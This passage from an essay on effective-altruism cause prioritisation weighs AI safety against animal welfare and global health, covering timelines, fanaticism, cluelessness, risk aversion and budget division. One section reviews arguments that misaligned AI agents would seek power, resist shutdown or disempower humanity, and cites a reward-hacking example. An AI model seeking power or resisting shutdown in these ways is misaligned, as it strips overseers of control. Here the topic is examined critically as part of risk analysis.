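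Taylor and MacAskill put little weight on their own numbers. They had expected the future to look best on long timelines. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured short ones. They consider the method more important than the result.

Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for 2027. Donors may do better by planning for about 2035, because a field can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. The effective altruism community has also grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six.

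For work that improves the future in other ways, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour still later dates, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then. The commenter who favoured short timelines called this the most appealing counterargument, but doubted that such work should be a large share of the total. The disagreement about dates is therefore partly about whether to aim at survival or at a better future (see "Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect").

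### Doubts about the danger itself

An early date for powerful AI would not by itself make AI safety the top priority, because the AI might not be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments that it would be. He uses Joe Carlsmith's version, which claims that by 2070:

- people will be able to build powerful AI agents, and will have strong incentives to do so
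- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use
- some misaligned agents will seek power over people, to the point of disempowering humanity
- this will be an existential catastrophe

The usual support for the middle steps is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all want it. Thorstad agrees that power is useful, but points out that money would also help him with many of his goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that a wide range of AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

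Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but some misalignment is harmless, such as valuing green tea slightly too much. He also accepts that there have been real failures in training. In one well-known case, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. He argues that such cases mostly involve simple systems with crude goals, while language models understand a good deal about what people want. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

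This last piece of evidence is weak. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, as Thorstad more or less concedes, and a model's answers can be a poor guide to how it acts, as "Animals in the long-run future" explains.

Thorstad also criticises mathematical results that seem to show that most agents would resist being switched off. The best known are by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their argument is roughly that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves many open. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open and we shuffle the rewards among all 100 at random, there is a 99% chance that the best one requires staying on.

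Thorstad replies that training doesn't produce values at random. There are many terrible things he could do to an old lady who needs help crossing the road, and only one of his options is to help her, but it isn't a matter of luck that he prefers to help. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland. Either they really would, and designers have an easy way to make them safe, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what real agents will do.

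*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which cites Thorstad on these results, gives a partial answer. It agrees that instrumental convergence often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. But it argues that the idea predicts more when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, since an agent that controlled everything could do nearly anything that a weaker agent could. So the ordinary choices of today's systems may be weak evidence of what a system would do if it could take over.

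That answer does not refute Thorstad's point about scruples, because an agent might see that total power would be useful and still not want to harm anyone to get it. A more direct objection to Thorstad is that he asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Carlsmith says that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, while Thorstad looks for proof that a wide range of agents would. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a few without scruples might be enough, provided the others fail to stop them.

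Thorstad's paper is best read as showing that some leading arguments are incomplete. It doesn't estimate the risk, which could still be high even if those arguments fail. His criticisms also don't apply to the risk that people will use obedient AI systems to seize power, which 80,000 Hours counts as part of AI risk. Still, someone whose estimate rested mainly on instrumental convergence has good reason to lower it. Thorstad thinks doubts like these may make global health, poverty and climate change relatively more attractive. Whether they change a donor's first choice depends on how much better AI safety looked than the alternatives beforehand.

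### When a mistaken probability changes the ranking

If a donor lowers their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of what it was, and assumes $1 billion still removes the same share of that risk, the benefits of AI safety calculated in "Present-day animal welfare against AI risk in one calculation" also fall to a tenth. The table uses that section's cautious figure for hens.

| Comparison | Original estimate | Risk ten times lower |
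|---|---|---|
| Against hens, if later centuries are very safe | AI ahead 2,400 times | AI ahead 240 times |
| Against hens, if risk stays at 20% every century | AI slightly ahead | Hens ahead 8 times |
| Against bednets, counting only people alive now | AI ahead 3 times | Bednets ahead 3 times |

A lead of thousands to one remains after the correction, but both narrow leads reverse. A donor who relies on the vast future can therefore be badly overconfident about AI and still choose the right cause by their own standards. Someone who prefers AI safety for the sake of people already alive needs a much more accurate estimate.

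Errors about timing usually matter less. With the invented figures in the leverage table, work aimed at the right date does about 3.7 times as much good in the 2027 scenario as in the 2045 one. An 18-year error could erase the lead over bednets, but not a lead of hundreds to one. Such an error would matter more for work that is useful only if AI arrives when expected, such as a detailed plan for today's leading AI companies.

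AI safety's large lead is more vulnerable if the estimates of AI risk and of how safe later centuries will be are wrong for the same reason. The lead depends on later centuries being very safe, and one of the main reasons to expect this is that advanced AI would help protect humanity. A sceptic who thinks AI will be too weak to threaten humanity may also think it will be too weak to protect humanity from other threats. If that sceptic lowers Ord's estimate of the risk from AI from 10% to 1% and keeps the rest of his one-in-six total, the risk this century is about 8%. If the risk stays at 8% in every later century, surviving this one is worth about 12 centuries. A dollar spent on AI safety then gains about 0.1 healthy years, compared with 0.33 for a dollar spent on hens.

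AI safety's lead over hens therefore survives a tenfold cut in the danger alone, but can be reversed by also doubting that the future will be safe. After the tenfold cut, the cautious figure for hens keeps them ahead only if the chance that later centuries will be very safe is below 0.3%. Many people would find so low a probability hard to defend on a question this uncertain. With Grilo's higher figure, hens stay ahead until the chance reaches nearly 6%.

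## From expected value to a division of money and careers

In the comparison with hens, AI safety could have the higher expected value even if the donor thought a very safe future had only a half-per-cent chance. That chance is not absurdly small, but a donor who always maximised expected value would also back a one-in-a-trillion chance if the possible benefit were large enough.

### Betting on tiny probabilities

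Fanaticism is the philosophers' name for the view that, however large a certain good and however small the chance of a greater one, the gamble is better if the greater good is large enough. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 and two charities. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, so that blissful minds might live forever. Even if donating to this research had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, it would have the higher expected value, and it still would if the malaria charity could save a billion lives. According to a summary of this Global Priorities Institute paper, Greaves and MacAskill count fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism.

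Whether AI safety is a bet of this kind depends partly on whether we consider one donor or many. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, so a $1,000 donation lowers it by about 1 in 100 billion and will almost certainly make no difference. But if a million such donors each refused for that reason, together they would fail to save an expected 80,000 lives, counting only people alive now. Fanaticism is a more serious worry when the value itself depends on a remote possibility, such as a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity settles the galaxy.

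Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments, which he credits to Nicholas Beckstead, goes by small steps:

1. Start with the certainty of saving one life.
2. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better.
3. Multiply that probability by 0.999999, and raise the number of lives to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. This seems better again.
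4. Keep going, each time accepting a very slightly lower probability for a vastly larger benefit.
5. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and further steps can make it as small as you like.
6. If every gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain.

The argument needs only two premises. One is that a large enough increase in the benefit can always make up for some small loss of probability. The other is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

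Few people want to give up transitivity, so most opponents reject one of the steps. They must then say that at some point no benefit, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Wilkinson accepts that some readers will think this a minor drawback, so he examines what such a view would imply in other cases.

Suppose we put a ceiling on value, so that saving *x* lives is worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 1,000,000), which never reaches 1. A 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000 lives is then about ten times as good as saving one life for certain. But if we multiply the lives on both sides by a million, saving a million people for certain becomes 500 times as good as a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving ten billion. Wilkinson finds it absurd that the ranking changes when the two choices have the same structure and every life counts the same. Someone who accepts the ceiling could reply that caution makes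 more sense when a million people are sure to be saved, but they would have to give up the idea that each extra life always matters equally.

Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. But if the cut-off is one in a million, a project with a chance just above that of curing one headache would take priority over a project with a chance just below it of saving everyone who will ever live. The cut-off would also let each of the million donors above ignore their own contribution.

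Wilkinson's last argument concerns a donor who rejects fanaticism, and so prefers a sure benefit to a long shot. The donor is also extremely unsure how much happiness and suffering the ancient Indus Valley contained. Nothing they do can change that amount, but it's part of the total value of the world. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, and it is very hard to deny that this makes it the better choice. Yet if the donor learned exactly how much happiness and suffering there was, they would prefer the sure benefit whatever the answer. So they should choose the long shot while knowing that better information would change their mind.

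In Wilkinson's example, the spread of the uncertainty must be at least the sure benefit divided by the probability of the long shot. If the sure benefit is one life and the long shot has a one-in-a-trillion chance, that is a trillion lives. We might be that unsure about life on other planets, though not about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that this uncertainty is enough to justify many gambles at odds of one in a billion, and probably longer odds too. Someone who rejects fanaticism might therefore still have to accept many long shots.

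Fanatics have a similar problem. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on forever, has infinite expected value. So however many lives it saved, someone who maximises expected value would want to swap the result for another try. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the general principles behind the Indus Valley argument and a related argument conflict with fanaticism itself.

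We also can't settle the matter by intuition alone, because people judge small probabilities badly. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) concludes that people who dislike fanaticism shouldn't adopt its opposite, and should accept that some long shots are neither better nor worse than a sure good. In such cases, a donor who agrees could reasonably choose either the long shot or the sure good.

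### When nobody knows which way the effects go

Large stakes can't guide a donor who can't tell whether their effects on the distant future will be good or bad. Some ignorance of this kind is harmless. Helping a stranger across the road might change which of their descendants are born, and one of those descendants might become a tyrant or stop one. Neither is more likely, so the possibilities cancel. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes such cases from harder ones, where there are real considerations on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Bednets are one of the harder cases because they affect population and economic growth, which in turn affect animals, the climate and the pace of technology.

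In the harder cases, a donor might think it unreasonable to settle on one probability. Suppose the future is worth either plus or minus 10²⁴ lives, and the donor can say only that the chance it will be good is between 49% and 52%. The expected value of survival is then somewhere between −2 × 10²² and +4 × 10²² lives. A bigger future widens this range in both directions without showing whether the expected value is positive or negative. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that uncertainty like this can also undermine the usual rankings of charities, including the preference for bednets over much less effective causes, because the long-run effects of every option are so hard to judge.

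*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates how ignorance about whether the far future will be good or bad would affect the case for reducing existential risk. On the strong form of the view, we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad thousands of years from now, so we should think both equally likely. The expected long-run value of survival is then zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of the people who would die in it.

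Kruus applies this to an imagined $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe this century. If the future contains 10¹⁶ good years of life, the cost per year of life saved is below $100 in five of six estimates. Kruus uses $100 as the figure for GiveWell's top charities. Under strong cluelessness, the estimates range from $32 to about $395,000, and only one is below $100.

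These last figures appear to be a hundred times too low, because they seem to leave out the assumption that the programme removes only 1% of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe this century is 2%, the highest estimate, and 400 billion years of life are at stake, removing 1% of the risk saves 80 million years at about $3,100 each. All six cost estimates would then be above $100 per year of life, which strengthens Kruus's conclusion.

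The same mistake seems to affect Kruus's more reassuring finding that a 50.1% chance of a good future is enough to put the programme ahead of GiveWell's charities on four of the six estimates. If the future will be either entirely good or equally bad, a 50.1% chance of a good one makes the expected value of survival only 0.2% of what it would be if a good future were certain. An estimate of $31 per year of life then becomes more than $15,000. Keeping it below $100 requires about a 66% chance of a good future.

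Much less confidence that the future will be good is enough if the future is larger or the work is cheaper. In the illustration with hens, AI safety gained 800 years of life per dollar if later centuries were very safe. It would still match the cautious figure for hens if the future had a 50.02% chance of being good and a 49.98% chance of being equally bad. But someone who is really clueless has no reason to put the chance of a good future at 50.02% rather than 49.98%.

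There is stronger evidence that detailed forecasts fail than that we are completely ignorant about the future. Kruus cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. But even if we can't predict elections, we can still have some reason to think that people will usually try to improve their own lives. Whether they would also try to improve the lives of animals and digital minds is a separate question, discussed in "Animals in the long-run future". Someone who has no idea whether humanity's survival is good can still work to make the future better if we do survive, provided they can tell which actions would help.

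### What risk-averse donors would choose

People who trust their probabilities may still not want to maximise expected value. Suppose one option has a 99% chance of saving ten people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected numbers saved are 9.9 and 12, but many people would choose to save the ten. In 2023, Rethink Priorities published a series of reports, the CURVE sequence, on how such attitudes affect the choice of cause. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, distinguishes three of them:

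- reluctance to risk the worst states of the world, such as extinction or enormous suffering
- reluctance to spend money that does nothing or does harm
- reluctance to act when the probabilities themselves are very uncertain

Duffy compared conservative existential-risk projects, which have smaller effects but are more likely to help and less likely to backfire, with speculative ones that could achieve more or do more damage. Her scores are powers of ten per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value and −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

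| Work | Expected value | Dislikes making no difference | Dislikes unknown probabilities | Dislikes the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative risk project, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative risk project, same duration | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Speculative risk project, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative risk project, same duration | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
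| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Speculative projects with long-lasting effects rank first for a donor who maximises expected value, but last for one who strongly dislikes either making no difference or acting on unknown probabilities. A longer future doesn't improve that last-place ranking, because a project that backfires would then do more damage. A donor who mainly fears the worst outcomes should still favour these projects, unless they also strongly dislike acting on unknown probabilities, which lowers the score of the longest-lasting project from 4 to −4.

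A little caution is enough to reject all four risk projects. Suppose someone would give up a certainty of saving ten people for a gamble on saving 1,000 only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success. An expected value maximiser would require just over 1%. According to Duffy's model, the more cautious person should fund none of the four.

Attitudes to risk also matter within each cause. In Duffy's model, campaigning for road safety laws in poorer countries has about a 24% chance of success and does about as much good in expectation as bednets. Even a low to moderate aversion to the risk of achieving nothing cuts its value relative to bednets by at least half.

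Cage-free campaigns do well in every column and were harmful only at the highest setting of one model. They help many animals and are likely to work. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the CURVE research, Clatterbuck (2024) says she hadn't expected animal work to do so well. The result partly reflects Rethink Priorities' own welfare ranges, which average 0.29 for hens, assuming hens can feel. If the range were only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns would probably still beat bednets, but by less than a factor of ten. Duffy also warns that many of her inputs are guesses and that she ignored diminishing returns. She stopped at 100,000 years, a tenth of the length of the future assumed in the estimate of 800 years per dollar.

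Clatterbuck describes another calculation by Duffy that counts only the next 120 to 180 years. Researchers who study existential risk typically say that an effective project removes between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points of risk per $1 billion. In this calculation, bednets are roughly as good as projects that remove less than 0.015 points, while projects that remove much more are 10 to 50 times as good as bednets. With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, cage-free campaigns are at least as good as the risk projects in every scenario Clatterbuck considers plausible. This agrees fairly well with the illustration in "Present-day animal welfare against AI risk in one calculation", where hens also came first if only living beings counted.

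These results don't show which attitude to have. A strong dislike of making no difference is hard to defend for a group of donors. Suppose 1,000 donors could each fund a separate project with a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and no chance of doing harm. If all of them did, there would be a 63% chance that at least one project worked, but each donor with this attitude would have a reason to refuse. Clatterbuck came to find this attitude less attractive, but the research made her more reluctant to act on uncertain probabilities. She noticed that much of the value of existential-risk work came from chances such as one in a million, and that she had no way of knowing whether the true figure was one in a billion.

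The reluctance to do harm is easier to defend, and it favours some existential-risk work over other such work. Clatterbuck suggests, with less confidence, that protective equipment and air filtration are good choices under any of the three attitudes, since they're unlikely to make a pandemic worse and are useful even if no catastrophe comes. Laboratories that create dangerous viruses to study them might prevent a disaster or cause one. For AI, she guesses that governance and safety tests are fairly safe choices, while a pause might be riskier if it let less careful developers get ahead.

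### A budget for each outlook

A donor who doesn't mind risk may still be unsure which moral outlook is right. One response is worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's term for putting substantial resources behind each outlook it finds plausible. The donor gives each outlook a budget and spends it on whatever does the most good by that outlook's standards.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million. It assigns a 10% probability to an outlook on which the long-run future matters and later centuries will be very safe, and a 90% probability to one on which only beings alive now count. Using the earlier figures, a dollar spent on AI safety gains 800 years on the long-run outlook and 0.032 on the other, while a dollar spent on hens gains 0.33 on both. The expected gains per dollar are about 80 years for AI safety and 0.33 for hens, so a foundation that maximises expected value gives everything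 to AI safety. If it instead divides the budget in proportion to the probabilities, AI safety gets $10 million and hens get $90 million.

| | Everything to AI safety | $10 million to AI safety, $90 million to hens |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained if the long-run outlook is right | 80 billion | 8 billion |
| Years gained if only living beings count | 3.2 million | 30 million |
| Expected years gained | 8 billion | 0.83 billion |

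Dividing the budget does over nine times as much good if only living beings count, but it reduces the expected total by about 90%. Someone who trusts the common unit will find this loss hard to accept. A supporter of divided budgets can reply that the two outlooks differ on what counts as a benefit, so if their years are added together, the outlook with the larger numbers always decides the result, even when it's probably wrong.

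Diminishing returns are a less controversial reason to divide money, but here they lead to very unequal shares. If each doubling of the AI safety budget did 240 times as much expected good as each doubling of the budget for hens, the best division of $100 million would give hens about $400,000.

The main objection to separate budgets is that the shares are arbitrary. In the example they match the probabilities, but the method also allows the foundation to give each outlook half, or more to the one with better opportunities. The shares also depend on how the foundation counts outlooks. If "only living beings count" is one outlook and concern for the long-run future is another, equal shares give AI safety half the money. If the foundation splits the first outlook into concern for living people and concern for living animals, AI safety gets a third, although nobody has learned anything new about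 AI. Fixed shares can also waste opportunities, for example when one outlook has an urgent chance to do good and the other would lose little by waiting.

A more extreme rule divides money so that the least satisfied outlook is as satisfied as possible. In the discussion of Tremlett (2026) in *Propose a debate topic*, Robi Rahman objected that anyone could then capture a donor's money by inventing an absurd theory whose demands would be badly unmet without it. His example was a shrimp god who will torture everyone unless all donations go to shrimp. Dividing the budget in proportion to each outlook's probability avoids this problem, because an absurd theory gets almost nothing.

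Rahman also argued that individual donors shouldn't divide their money, even if they're unsure about morality. A small donor barely affects how much each cause receives overall, so they can give everything to the one they think most underfunded and leave it to the community as a whole to spread its money. Another commenter replied that a donor might decide as if their moral views were parties bargaining in a parliament. Rahman doubted that this would lead two views to share the money, since the view with more votes could outvote the other. He then noted that they might agree to share if a lottery, rather than a vote, decided which one got its way. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* defends dividing for a different reason, which also applies to individuals. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, a donor who supports both has a 75%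 chance of achieving something, so people who dislike risk have a good reason to split a donation.

Careers are harder to divide, since few people can work on AI safety and farmed animals at once. A community can still spread its people over several causes, and it makes sense for each person to consider where they would be most productive. Someone who would be ten times as productive in animal advocacy as in AI safety should choose advocacy if they think the average AI safety worker does five times as much good as the average advocate, but not if they think the ratio is 2,400.

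### Where the money and people go

Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) says the organization approved over $400 million that year to help people and farm animals. If both figures count grants in the same way, roughly 40% of the total went to these causes, and the rest was available for AI safety, biosecurity and everything else.

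In 2026 the balance moved towards global health. Coefficient Giving raised its planned giving to the programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had given to all causes the year before. It calls this a one-off surge. It says that it expects much more philanthropic money for such work in the future, and that spending now fills gaps and helps charities prepare to use larger sums. So the increase is not evidence that it has become less worried about AI. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and may commit $1 billion or more in 2026.

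80,000 Hours, by contrast, now concentrates on AGI. "What is being compared, and how" lists the assumptions 80,000 Hours states for its ranking. Its focus doesn't imply that everyone should work on AI, because an organisation can also specialise when it thinks others already cover the remaining causes.

Outsiders sometimes explain these choices differently. Clatterbuck thinks two ideas have moved a lot of money within effective altruism: that people should maximise expected value, and that doing so puts existential risk above everything else. But a funder that gives $1 billion to global health is plainly not following both. In the discussion of Tremlett's post, Toby Ord described the community's work on AI as more "a full-on bet" on early timelines than a hedge against them. People who chose that work may believe that early dates deserve most of the effort, for the reasons in "How confident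 one can be about AI timelines and AI risk".

Rethink Priorities still calculates expected value, but it now also applies other decision rules and looks for options that do well on several of them. It does not find the arguments for any single rule decisive.

Votes on the EA Forum give some idea of what active members think. In October 2024, readers voted on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. Tremlett, who ran the debate, later wrote that it had come fairly close to "too much agreement", which probably left less room for people to change their minds. Readers chose whether to take part, so the vote is a poor guide to the views of the whole movement. The question also covered only an extra $100 million, and someone could favour spending that on animals because they thought global health already had far more money.
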